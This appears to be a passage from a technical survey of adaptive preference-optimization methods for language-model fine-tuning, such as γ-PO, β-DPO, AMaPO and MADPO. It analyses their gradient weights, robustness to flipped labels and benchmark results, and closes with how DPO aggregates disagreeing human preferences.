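γ-PO reduces the weight on near ties only slightly. In the table, the weight at m = 0 falls by only 2%, because a target of 4 is so high that a pair at zero is already close to full weight. The biggest reduction is at m = 3, where the model ranks the pair correctly but by less than the target. A smaller base target would make the weight on near ties more sensitive to changes in the target, but it would also narrow the spread between targets unless τ shrinks too. With γ₀ = 0.4 and τ = 10, the targets can't differ by more than about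 4%, so the cut from 0.4 to 0.2 would be impossible.

γ-PO's targets are also never negative, so a pair at m = 0 always has a weight of at least 0.5. In ODPO, targets can be negative, so the weight at m = 0 can fall below 0.5.

γ-PO also carries some risk of reinforcing label errors the model has already learned. If the model memorises a flipped label, the pair's margin becomes large and positive, and γ-PO raises the pair's target as it would for any other pair the model is confident about. In the example, a memorised flip at m = 5 gets a weight of 0.32, compared with 0.27 under the fixed target.

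### Is it adaptive label smoothing?

Sun and colleagues argue that γ-PO amounts to label smoothing with a separate rate for each pair, high on ambiguous pairs and low on confident ones. Their theorem sets the γ-PO loss equal to a smoothed loss with the base target,

−log σ(m − γ_i) = −(1 − ε) log σ(m − γ₀) − ε log σ(−m − γ₀)

and solves for the smoothing rate ε. If γ_i is close to γ₀, the result is

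ε ≈ (γ_i − γ₀) σ(γ₀ − m) / [log(1 + e^(γ₀+m)) − log(1 + e^(γ₀−m))]

The denominator has the same sign as m. When the model ranks a pair correctly and the pair's target is lowered, the numerator is negative and the denominator is positive, so the smoothing rate is negative. In the example above, the formula gives about −4% at m = 3 and +0.7% at m = 5. This sharpens the label on the less certain pair and smooths it on the more certain one, which is the reverse of the claim. The approximation also requires the change in the target to be much smaller than m, so it doesn't hold for the near ties that the method is meant for, and at m = 0 the formula divides by zero.

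The trouble comes from comparing the values of the two losses. Lowering a target lowers the loss, while smoothing raises it whenever m is positive, so the two can match only if the smoothing rate is negative. Training, however, depends on the slope of the loss. Setting the slopes with respect to m equal gives

ε = [σ(γ₀ − m) − σ(γ_i − m)] / [σ(γ₀ − m) + σ(γ₀ + m)]

This is positive when γ_i is below γ₀ and negative when it is above, as Sun and colleagues intended. A lowered target therefore acts like a softer label, while a raised target acts like a negative smoothing rate, as though more than 100% of people had chosen the preferred answer.

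The rate does not keep rising as the margin falls, though. In the example it is 3.9% at m = 3, 1.0% at m = 0 and 0.01% at m = −5. Ordinary smoothing at a rate of 10% would reduce the weight of the pair at −5 much more. The equivalence also holds only at one margin at a time, and unlike constant smoothing, γ-PO has no finite margin at which the gradient is zero.

Sun and colleagues compare γ-PO with a method they call rDPO, but the formula they print under that name is for cDPO, a label-smoothing method whose effect on the gradient weight is the opposite of rDPO's. If the experiments used the printed formula, they tested cDPO and not rDPO. The tables below call this baseline "smoothing".

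### Results on four models

The experiments used instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. As in SimPO, each preference pair consists of the answers that a reward model called ArmoRM scored highest and lowest out of five for an UltraFeedback prompt. This removes many of the near ties, as measured by ArmoRM's scores, that γ-PO is designed to handle. Sun and colleagues list a dataset of Llama 3 answers as the training data for their published Qwen model, so at least that model was not trained on its own answers.

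The next table gives the mean of three win rates: the length-controlled and raw rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the rate on Arena-Hard. β-DPO adjusts β during training.

| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.7 | 19.9 | 64.6 | 39.5 |
| DPO with smoothing | 42.0 | 20.7 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| β-DPO | 42.9 | 20.5 | 65.0 | 41.6 |
| γ-DPO | 42.0 | 21.0 | 67.6 | 45.7 |
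| SimPO | 44.1 | 26.9 | 63.6 | 40.2 |
| SimPO with smoothing | 45.0 | 27.1 | 64.9 | 44.0 |
| β-SimPO | 45.2 | 27.7 | 64.3 | 41.0 |
| γ-SimPO | 47.1 | 29.0 | 66.6 | 46.0 |

γ-SimPO beat SimPO on all four models, by 3.5 points on average, and γ-DPO beat DPO on all four by 2.9. On Llama, β-DPO did better than γ-DPO. Consistent gains across four models are the best evidence for the method, since chance alone would not often produce them.

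The headline 4.4% average improvement is the mean of twelve relative gains (three scores on four models) of γ-SimPO over the best baseline for each score. In percentage points, the mean gain is 1.5, and the standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are 1.2 to 1.5. The largest gain was 4.9 points, in Qwen's length-controlled win rate. These baselines exclude the other add-ons to SimPO. SimPO with smoothing scored 38.8% on that win rate, almost the same as γ-SimPO's 39.0%. If the smoothed and β versions of SimPO are counted as baselines, the mean gain falls to about 0.7 points.

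Smoothing improved SimPO on all four models here and DPO on three of them. The later results of Xu and colleagues agree with the SimPO finding but not with the DPO finding.

Some of the gain over SimPO may come from tuning. For Mistral, γ-SimPO used a listed γ of 0.15, while the values searched for SimPO were 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0. If both lists use the same units, SimPO was never tried with a base target as small as γ-SimPO's. At a typical margin of 0.18, halving the base target from 0.75 (the smallest SimPO option at β = 2.5) to 0.375 lowers the gradient weight by about 14%. Adapting the target for each pair has a much smaller effect. Within the plotted range of 0.23 to 0.28, moving the target away from 0.25 changes the weight by 0.7% for a pair at the tenth percentile of margins and by 2% for one at the ninetieth. Changes that small seem unlikely to produce a 2-point gain, but a better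 base target might. Running SimPO with a fixed target margin and the same settings as γ-SimPO would have tested this, but the paper does not include that run.

The results for different values of τ suggest something similar. Sun and colleagues trained the Gemma model with τ at 1, 3, 10, 20 and 30, and all three scores rose up to 20 and then fell. At 20, the largest target is at most 1.28 times the smallest, so the model did best with nearly equal targets and worse with stronger adaptation. The best values for the other models were 10, 10 and 3, so a developer has to tune τ for each model. Sun and colleagues list this extra setting as a limitation they hope to remove.

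The Gemma baseline also looks a little low. Meng, Xia and Chen, in *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, describe their own SimPO run on this model, again with labels from ArmoRM. That run produced the 9-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, which had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%. Sun and colleagues obtained 70.9% for SimPO and 72.0% for γ-SimPO. The 1.5-point gap between the two SimPO runs could be due to the version of the evaluation software, which Sun and colleagues say affects their scores, but it is larger than the 1.1-point gain they attribute to γ-PO on this measure.

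On MT-Bench, γ-DPO averaged 9.10 out of 10, compared with 9.05 for DPO, and γ-SimPO averaged 9.18, compared with 8.98 for SimPO. These differences are too small to tell the methods apart.

### Flipped labels

To test robustness directly, Sun and colleagues reversed a random 10% or 20% of the labels and trained the Mistral model again with the four SimPO variants. These are the average scores over the same three measures:

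| Method | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | Fall from 0% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
| SimPO with smoothing | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| β-SimPO | 27.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| γ-SimPO | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 4.3 |

γ-SimPO had the highest average at every flip rate, and the paper concludes that it handles flipped data better. But it also lost the most. Its lead over SimPO was 2.1 points without added flips, 1.4 at 10% and 1.6 at 20%, so it started ahead and stayed ahead without declining more slowly. A method that resists flips should gain ground as the flips increase. Its lead over the best of the other two variants shrank from 1.3 points to 0.3.

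With 20% of labels flipped, γ-SimPO's remaining lead comes entirely from Arena-Hard, where it scored 21.9% and the others scored between 18.7% and 19.6%. On AlpacaEval 2 it trailed β-SimPO by 0.4 points with length control and 1.6 points without. Smoothing lost the least, even though its rate was probably too low for the heavier noise, since the search only covered values up to 0.1, half the share of flipped labels.

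This outcome is consistent with the gradient weights. Random flips affect clear pairs as often as close ones, and γ-PO has almost no effect on clear pairs once the model disagrees with the label. It could slightly reduce the effect of flips on near ties, but those flips do less harm anyway.

The γ-PO paper does not test the method on labels that are wrong mainly on near ties, which would be a more favourable test. Chittepu and colleagues simulated noise of this kind for their own method, DPO-PoP, which compares the strength of two preferences. They reversed that comparison more often when the two strengths were similar, and report that DPO-PoP held up well. The result does not carry over to γ-PO, because their noise changed which preference counted as stronger, not which answer was preferred.

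### A later test on human labels

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, included γ-PO among the baselines for a method of their own. They applied it to DPO and trained two Llama models on HelpSteer3, a dataset labelled by people, with one random seed. A reward model then compared the answers with those of plain DPO on two separate sets of prompts. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

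| Model | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 47.3% (42.5 to 52.0) | 54.6% (51.3 to 57.9) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 53.6% (48.8 to 58.4) | 49.8% (46.4 to 53.2) |

Only one of the four results is distinguishable from 50%, and for each model one set of prompts favours γ-PO and the other favours DPO. On their face, these results fail to reproduce the gains that Sun and colleagues reported.

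The settings make it a weak test of adaptive margins, however. Khorasani and colleagues kept τ at 10 and tuned the base target on the smaller model, where 0.02 worked best among 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4. With γ₀ = 0.02, the formula allows the largest target to exceed the smallest by only 0.2%, and the gradient weight of a pair at m = 0 is 0.505 instead of 0.5, so the method they trained was nearly the same as plain DPO. The tuning result also agrees with the finding in *RainbowPO* that DPO performed worse with a target margin added.

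The win rates also show how noisy such comparisons are. Two models trained with nearly identical losses, from the same starting model and with the same seed, still differed: one had a 54.6% win rate against the other, with a confidence interval that excludes 50%. That interval covers only the choice of prompts, not the variation between training runs. Sun and colleagues list one seed each in their published settings for the Llama and Qwen models, and most of their gains over the best baseline are smaller than 4.6 points.

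## Other adaptive schemes, and which pairs should be pushed hardest

γ-PO gives the highest targets to pairs the model already separates well. Other methods vary β, the target margin or the weight on the loss, and some of them do the reverse of γ-PO and push hardest on pairs the model has not learned. Five of these methods work as follows:

| Method | What varies | Signal | Where it is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
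| β-DPO | β, for each batch | the model's own margins | batches with large average margins |
| SP²DPO | β, for each pair | other language models' judgements, made before training | clear and confident preferences |
| α-DPO | target margin | movement away from the reference model | pairs where the model has moved towards the chosen answer |
| AMaPO | target margin | the model's margin compared with the batch average | pairs below the average |
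| MADPO | weight on the loss | a separate reward model | narrow wins that the reward model agrees with |

### Changing β

β-DPO grew out of an experiment on how the best β depends on the data. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained small models on Anthropic's dialogues, where the two answers are often of similar quality. They also made a second version with a wider gap, in which a fine-tuned model wrote every rejected answer. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the wide-gap pairs, a higher β tended to help. The two datasets also differ in who wrote the rejected answers, so the size of the gap may not be the only cause.

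Their method sets a new β for each batch:

β = β₀ × [1 + α(average margin in the batch − M₀)]

Here M₀ is a running average of past margins and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and M₀ = 1, a batch with an average margin of 2 gets a β of 0.15, and one with an average of 0 gets 0.05. Wu and colleagues found that using a separate β for each pair could make training unstable. One possible reason is that β can turn negative. In this example, a pair with a margin of −2 would get a β of −0.05, and the loss would then push the model further from the label. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that β can also turn negative for a whole batch, though with these settings the average margin would have to fall below −1.

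β-DPO also filters each batch by sampling pairs according to a bell curve centred on M₀. If the margins have a standard deviation of 1, pairs at −1 and at 3 both get about 14% of the sampling weight of a pair at 1. Wu and colleagues regard very negative margins as possible labelling errors and very positive ones as pairs with little left to teach.

SP²DPO decides β before training starts. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, asked three language models to rate how large the difference between two answers is, and how confident they are that the difference is real and the label justified. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and

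β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

An obvious difference, rated 0.9 for both size and confidence, gets a β of 0.25, while a doubtful one, rated 0.2 for size and 0.5 for confidence, gets 0.06.

Both methods therefore give a higher β to wider gaps, but for opposite reasons. Wu and colleagues consider a high β cautious, while He and colleagues consider it a stronger push. Each is right at a different stage of training. Let Δ be the margin before multiplying by β, in units of log probability. The push on a pair is βσ(−βΔ):

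| Δ | Push at β = 0.03 | Push at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.019 | 0.299 |
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

A high β pushes ten times as hard at the start and about fifteen times as hard on a badly misranked pair, but it almost stops pushing once the model has learned the preference. Kruzhilov models the end point by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops when the push falls below a tolerance τ, which gives

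Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

Kruzhilov estimated a tolerance of about 0.0006 from runs with plain gradient descent. At that tolerance, Δ would end near 130 for β = 0.03 and near 21 for β = 0.3. High-β pairs have more influence in a short run, but low-β pairs move further in a long one. The ratio between the table's two columns depends on Δ, so no fixed weight on the loss can reproduce the effect of changing β, as He and colleagues prove.

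If the annotating models recognise a flipped label and report low confidence, SP²DPO protects against it well, because the push on a badly misranked pair falls by a factor of up to fifteen. The results on AlpacaEval 2 are modest, however. These are length-controlled win rates, where the random version draws each β from the same range and plain DPO uses the best of three values:

| Model | Random β | SP²DPO, all annotators | Plain DPO, tuned |
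|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 6.0% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 39.4% | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 32.0% | 34.2% | 34.8% |

The judgements beat random values on all three models, so they contain useful information. But a single well-chosen β did at least as well, without the nine annotations that SP²DPO needed for each of about 60,000 pairs. He et al. report that the best combination of annotator and prompt beat tuned DPO by 0.1 points on Qwen and 1.1 on Gemma, but they picked that combination by its score on the same benchmark.

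*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) varies β within a pair. If the chosen answer has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the DPO loss is five times steeper with respect to the rejected answer's probability. AdaDPO evens out the slopes by multiplying the chosen answer's β by the ratio of the two answers' gains over the reference model, averaged per token and capped at 2. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, DPO's slopes are already equal when measured against log probabilities, so whether an imbalance exists depends on the scale.

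AdaDPO affects training on noisy labels, although it is not a method for handling them. On a misranked pair the ratio is below 1, so the model raises the chosen answer's probability less than under DPO. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods at 16 combinations of learning rate and β, a fairer test than most in this field. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of them, and its best result was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, DPO was slightly ahead, within the margin of error.

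### Raising the target for learned or unlearned pairs

α-DPO and AMaPO both replace SimPO's fixed target margin, but they move it in opposite directions. For α-DPO, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, use the loss

−log σ(u − γ − αM\*)

Here u is SimPO's difference in length-normalised reward, and M\* is the ordinary DPO margin, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the dataset. The target is therefore highest where the model has already moved furthest towards the chosen answer. Wu and colleagues found that the reference model's preference between the two answers fluctuated almost at random. They argue that DPO's hidden target, which comes from that preference, is therefore uninformative, and that SimPO's fixed target ignores differences between pairs.

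They also state that α = 1 corresponds to DPO, but their formula does not support this. Without the rescaling and length normalisation, the quantity inside σ is (1 − α)βs + αβs_ref − γ, where s and s_ref are the log-probability differences under the trained and reference models. At α = 1, the trained model drops out. In practice α is small. At α = 0.1, a pair two standard deviations above the mean has a target only 0.2 higher, which changes its gradient weight by at most 0.05.

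Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue for the opposite direction. A large target on a pair the model already ranks correctly wastes training on something it knows, they say, and a small target on a misranked pair leaves the error in place. They compute the average μ and standard deviation s_b of SimPO's margins r in each batch. A pair above the average gets a target of zero. A pair below it gets

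β exp(μ(μ − r)/s_b)

The exponential is above 1 for any pair below the average, so the target jumps from zero to at least β, which Deng and colleagues set to 2 or 3. The next table shows gradient weights for a batch with an average of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and β = 2, compared with SimPO at a fixed target of 1:

| Margin r | AMaPO target | Weight, AMaPO | Weight, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 24.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
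| 0 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The huge target at r = −4 hardly matters, because the weight cannot exceed 1 and SimPO's weight there is already close to that. AMaPO's main effect is an abrupt change in weight at the batch average, so two nearly identical pairs, at r = 0.9 and r = 1.1, get weights that differ by a factor of three. If the batch average is negative, the effect reverses, and the pairs above the average get the positive targets.

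The theory behind AMaPO does not quite lead to this rule. Deng and colleagues define the ideal target as the true difference in reward between the two answers, which is close to zero for a near tie. They cannot observe that difference, so they use the batch average instead. A near tie usually falls below the average and therefore gets a large target, although their definition would give it almost none.

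### MADPO's reward model

Rho's method, MADPO, takes its signal from outside the model in training. It first trains a reward model on the same preference pairs. If h is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, MADPO multiplies the DPO loss by

w = σ(ch)/σ(h)

The factor c is well above 1 when h is close to zero, equals 1 when |h| reaches a threshold τ, and is below 1 when |h| is larger. For h below −τ, MADPO sets w to 1.

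Suppose many people label the same pair and a share σ(h) prefer the first answer. After weighting, the labels favouring that answer have a total weight of σ(ch) and those against it σ(−ch), so DPO learns a margin of ch instead of h. With h = 0.5 and c = 4, a 62% preference becomes an 88% preference. Rho describes this as amplifying the signal from hard, informative pairs.

With one label per pair, the weight depends mostly on whether the reward model agrees with that label. At c = 4 the weights are:

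| Reward model's margin h | Weight w |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.003 |
| −0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.1 |

No pair can gain more than a factor of two, but a pair whose label the reward model moderately rejects loses nearly all its weight. MADPO therefore both emphasises hard pairs and filters out labels that the reward model contradicts, much as Dr. DPO does using the trained model's own margins. The weight returns to 1 as h approaches −τ, so with τ = 7, a label that the reward model rejects at h = −8 counts fully, while one at h = −2 hardly counts. Rho included this cap for stability, because at h = −10 and c = 0.1 the uncapped weight would be about 5,900.

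The reduction for easy pairs is much weaker than the description suggests. For positive h, w never falls below one half, and even with many labels per pair the reduction lowers the learned margin by at most log 2, or about 0.69.

### When a misranked pair is probably mislabelled

Deng and colleagues want training to concentrate on the model's errors, and Rho considers narrow preferences the most informative. Sun and colleagues, who developed γ-PO, instead favour well-separated pairs because they consider low-margin pairs the most likely to be ambiguous or noisy. FocalPO (Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the weight of misranked pairs and concentrates on those the model already ranks correctly.

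Which side is right depends on two numbers. Suppose labels flip at a rate ε regardless of difficulty, and the model orders a share a of pairs correctly, independently of the flips. A pair is misranked either because the model is right and the label flipped, with probability εa, or because the model is wrong and the label correct, with probability (1 − ε)(1 − a). If both are wrong they agree, and the pair is not misranked. The probability that a misranked pair is mislabelled is therefore

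εa / [εa + (1 − ε)(1 − a)]

| Model's accuracy a | ε = 5% | ε = 10% | ε = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 21% | 44% |
| 80% | 17% | 31% | 57% |
| 90% | 32% | 50% | 75% |
| 95% | 50% | 68% | 86% |

The two explanations are equally likely when a = 1 − ε. Below that accuracy, most misranked pairs have correct labels, so an extra push on them helps more often than it harms. Above it, the reverse is true. At a flip rate of 10%, AMaPO's approach suits a model that orders 70% of pairs correctly, and discounting suits one that orders 95% correctly. A model can cross this threshold during training, which is a reason to push harder on misranked pairs early and discount them later.

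A developer cannot observe a directly, because held-out labels contain flips too. Against held-out labels with the same flip rate, a model at the threshold scores (1 − ε)² + ε². This is 82% at ε = 10% but only 62.5% at ε = 25%, so a developer may need to stop pushing misranked pairs harder while measured accuracy still looks poor. If a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's dialogues are flipped, the earlier estimate puts plain DPO's true accuracy there at 77%, which implies that 53% of the pairs it misranks are mislabelled. A rule that treats all misranked pairs alike would therefore gain little on that dataset, whether it pushed them harder or more gently.

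The size of the margin gives more information. If the model's confidence is justified and ε is 10%, RE-PO's formula gives a 15% probability that a pair at m = −0.5 is mislabelled, compared with 86% at m = −4. The best approach would then be to push hard on slightly misranked pairs and discount badly misranked ones. AMaPO keeps full weight on badly misranked pairs, and so does γ-PO in practice, since its lower targets barely affect them. β-DPO's filter has roughly the right shape, but it peaks at the average margin, which can rise well above zero during training.

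### When flips cluster on near ties

The calculation changes if labelling errors occur mainly where the two answers are close. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with no flipped labels, and half are near ties, with 20% of labels flipped, so the average flip rate is still 10%. Suppose also that the model correctly orders 95% of the clear pairs and 65% of the near ties, or 80% overall.

Every misranked clear pair now has a correct label, so pushing on these pairs is right no matter how accurate the model becomes. Of the misranked near ties, 32% are mislabelled, and the share across all misranked pairs is 28%, close to the 31% that the formula gives for random flips. But near ties make up 89% of the misranked pairs, so most of the extra push goes to pairs whose order hardly matters, and it does less damage and less good than it would under random flips.

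Ideally, a method would push on clear pairs that the model misranks and leave near ties alone. The model's own margin can't be used to separate the two early in training, because a clear preference the model has not learned yet looks the same as a tie. AMaPO raises the target for both, and γ-PO lowers it for both. An outside signal could separate them, which favours SP²DPO's ratings and, in principle, MADPO's reward model. However, reward models are least reliable on near ties (Llama 2's scored about 55% on the closest pairs), and MADPO's amplification is strongest at small values of h. Rho acknowledges that a high c_max, the upper limit on c, risks fitting noise in these pairs.

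### Tests of AMaPO

Deng and colleagues compared AMaPO with SimPO and α-DPO on four models. Besides AlpacaEval 2 they used RM-Bench, which measures how often a model ranks the better of two subtly different answers higher, including when the worse answer has the more attractive style. The table gives length-controlled win rates and average ranking accuracy:

| Starting model | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | α-DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | AMaPO, AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO, RM-Bench | α-DPO, RM-Bench | AMaPO, RM-Bench |
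|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 22.0 | 21.7 | 26.4 | 56.9 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 44.7 | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 56.5 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.5 | 17.2 | 24.3 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 32.1 | 34.2 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 55.5 |

AMaPO beat SimPO on every model and both measures. Its advantage on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 2.8 points with length control but 0.5 points without it, so much of the gain comes from shorter answers. On the Llama base model, AMaPO's answers were 11% shorter than SimPO's. Deng and colleagues write that they tuned every baseline, but their SimPO scores on both Mistral models match to the decimal those that Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024, so they may be the original results rather than new runs.

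The comparison with α-DPO is more informative about the dispute. AMaPO and α-DPO move the target in opposite directions, but their RM-Bench scores differ by at most 0.4 points on three of the four models, and their win rates differ by at most 0.5 points on the two instruction-tuned models. If AMaPO's gains came mainly from pushing on low-margin pairs, α-DPO should have done clearly worse on these models too.

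The ablation points the same way for the instruction-tuned Llama model. The figures are length-controlled win rates, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points:

| Version | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full AMaPO | 26.4 | 46.1 |
| Without normalisation | 24.8 | 44.2 |
| Without the exponential | 24.0 | 47.1 |
| Without the adaptive part (neither of the above) | 20.7 | 47.2 |
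| Without the zero target above the average | 22.3 | 48.6 |

Every component helped on the base model. On the instruction-tuned model, however, removing the adaptive part raised the win rate from 46.1% to 47.2%, and letting above-average pairs keep a target raised it to 48.6%. Deng and colleagues still call the full design essential, citing its MT-Bench score of 7.2, compared with 6.7 to 7.0 for the other versions.

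The earlier calculation may explain this. On pairs resembling the training data, AMaPO's ranking accuracy was 77% for the base model and 84% for the instruction-tuned one. If 10% of labels were flipped at random, about 37% of the base model's misranked pairs would be mislabelled, compared with 58% of the instruction-tuned model's. Pushing on misranked pairs would then help the base model and harm the instruction-tuned one. But the true flip rates are unknown, and the two models learned from different labels.

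Ranking accuracy and writing quality also did not always improve together. When Deng and colleagues estimated the average margin from 64 pairs instead of 16, accuracy on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons rose from 24.5% to 25.8%, but the base model's length-controlled win rate fell from 27.9% to 22.1%, about the same as SimPO's. They suggest that pushing too hard on difficult pairs makes the model's output distribution too narrow.

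### Tests of MADPO

Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on TL;DR and had a Gemini model compare summaries of 1,000 posts in both orders. Across five sampling temperatures, MADPO beat plain DPO by 31 to 35 points and β-DPO by 2 to 11 points in net win rate (wins minus losses). The standard error was up to 3 points, so the smallest lead over β-DPO could be due to chance.

Amplification accounts for nearly all of the gain. With only the amplification, the net win rate against the starting model was 80% to 83%, compared with 48% to 52% with only the reduction on easy pairs and 42% to 45% for plain DPO. Rho concludes that learning aggressively from hard pairs matters most. But the amplified version also suppresses labels that the reward model contradicts, which could be just as important given how noisy TL;DR's labels are. Dropping those pairs and running plain DPO on the rest would help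 separate the two effects.

β matters a great deal here too. In a separate test with β fixed at 0.1, MADPO's net win rate against the starting model was only 39% to 59%, depending on c_max. Rho tuned β for every method over the same three values, but used one learning rate throughout.

Rho proves a theorem about errors in the reward model but does not test their effect experimentally. The theorem says that the loss on any pair changes by at most a constant times the error in the reward model's parameters. Part of that error remains however large the dataset is. The theorem does not guarantee the quality of the trained model. It also measures error relative to an ideal reward model whose rewards explain the labels through the Bradley-Terry model. If some labels are flipped, the reward model learns from those flips too, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

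### Which methods faced flipped labels

In one test, Rho reversed 30% of the labels, choosing pairs with a large reward-model margin, but measured only the size of the gradients. The gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the cap and stayed close to plain DPO's with it. This shows that the cap keeps training stable, but not that it resists flipped labels, because it gives exactly these pairs the same weight as plain DPO.

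The flipped-label comparison in the section on γ-PO included the SimPO version of β-DPO, whose scores fell slightly less than SimPO's. Deng and colleagues compared AMaPO, α-DPO and SimPO on unaltered labels only, and they note that the dataset's noise level could distort their estimate of the target. The main SP²DPO experiments by He and colleagues also use UltraFeedback's original labels, so they do not test whether the annotating models would detect a flipped label.

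## When labels conflict because people disagree

Suppose 70% of the labels on one kind of answer pair favour answer A and 30% favour answer B. This could be because everyone prefers A and 30% of the labels are flipped, or because 70% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and every label is correct. If each person gives one label, both situations produce the same data, so a training method cannot treat them differently.

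A developer who runs rDPO with an assumed flip rate of 0.3 is in effect treating the 30% of labels against A as mistakes. rDPO corrects for random flips on average by turning a recorded share q into (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the assumed flip rate, and (0.7 − 0.3)/0.4 is 1. The model therefore moves towards unanimity for A, and no finite margin stops it. That is the right outcome if the 30% are mistakes, but if they come from people with different tastes, the correction removes those people's preferences. The default versions of Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO move towards the same result without an assumed flip rate. RE-PO, which estimates each annotator's reliability, can rate someone who consistently holds a minority view as unreliable.

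*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises another possibility, that some people have no preference but the form makes them choose. If 40% of people prefer A and the other 60% choose at random, the split is again 70/30.

Asking people twice would help show why 70% of labels favour A. If labels flip independently each time, 49% of people (0.7 × 0.7) would choose A both times. If people have lasting tastes, 70% would. If 40% always prefer A and the rest are indifferent and choose at random, 55% would. But few DPO datasets allow this check, so the developer has to rely on an assumption from outside the data.

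### How far a 70/30 split moves the model

Plain DPO makes no correction, so its implicit rewards converge to values that imply a 70% chance of A winning, as in the fixed-margin example. The model's own probabilities move much further, because DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (7/3)^(1/β), which is about 4,800 at β = 0.1.

IPO, which uses a squared loss with a finite target, moves much less. By the formula that Xu and colleagues derive for mixed labels, its log-probability difference settles at (1 − 2 × 0.3)/(2τ), where τ is IPO's regularisation setting. With τ = 0.1 this is 2, so the odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7. The table compares the methods, starting from a reference model that gives both answers the same probability:

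| Method, with β or τ = 0.1 | Odds of A over B multiplied by | Resulting share of A |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 7 | 88% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.3 | 25 | 96% |
| DPO | 4,800 | 99.98% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.3 | no limit | approaches 100% |

Under DPO, the 30% who prefer B would almost never see it. IPO is gentler here mainly because it shifts the model less, whatever the vote. DPO with β = 0.42 would respond to this 70/30 split just as IPO does, but the two would still differ on lopsided votes. For a 99/1 split, DPO at that β multiplies the odds of the majority's choice by about 50,000 and IPO by about 130.

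At β = 1, DPO would train the model to write A 70% of the time, matching the vote. Whether the model should do this or always give the majority's answer depends on what it is for. In practice, developers make this choice implicitly when they tune β for a benchmark.

### Pooled votes and the Borda count

The Bradley-Terry model assumes one shared reward, so it can fail to fit the combined votes of people with different rewards, even if each person follows the model perfectly. Suppose half of all people give A a reward 4 higher than B's and B a reward 4 higher than C's, and the other half are indifferent between all three. A then beats B in 74% of votes, and B beats C in 74%. A single Bradley-Terry model that matched both figures would give A 89% of the votes against C, but A actually gets 75%, so no single set of rewards fits all three comparisons.

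*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model in this case ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO's implicit reward. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer equals its average win rate in the data. The predicted rate rises with the answer's implicit reward, so ranking answers by implicit reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. Both proofs assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give each answer any reward.

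The Borda count depends on how many people prefer an answer and only weakly on how much they care. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two answers:

| Group | Reward of answer 1 | Reward of answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% of people | 0.5 | −10 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The majority slightly prefers answer 2, but the minority finds it offensive, so answer 1 has the higher average reward even though answer 2 wins 56% of votes. Starting from the reference model, DPO with β = 0.1 would multiply the ratio of answer 2's probability to answer 1's by about 11. Maximising the average reward with the same β would divide that ratio by about 400. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the standard way of combining feedback gives too little weight to strong preferences and too much to weak or uncertain ones.

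Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The assistant learns from their votes to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but deprives the others of information they badly need. But the researchers also warn against giving intense preferences their full weight, since a small group with extreme views could then control the model. Annotators may also have a reason to exaggerate, and the Borda count already gives voters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

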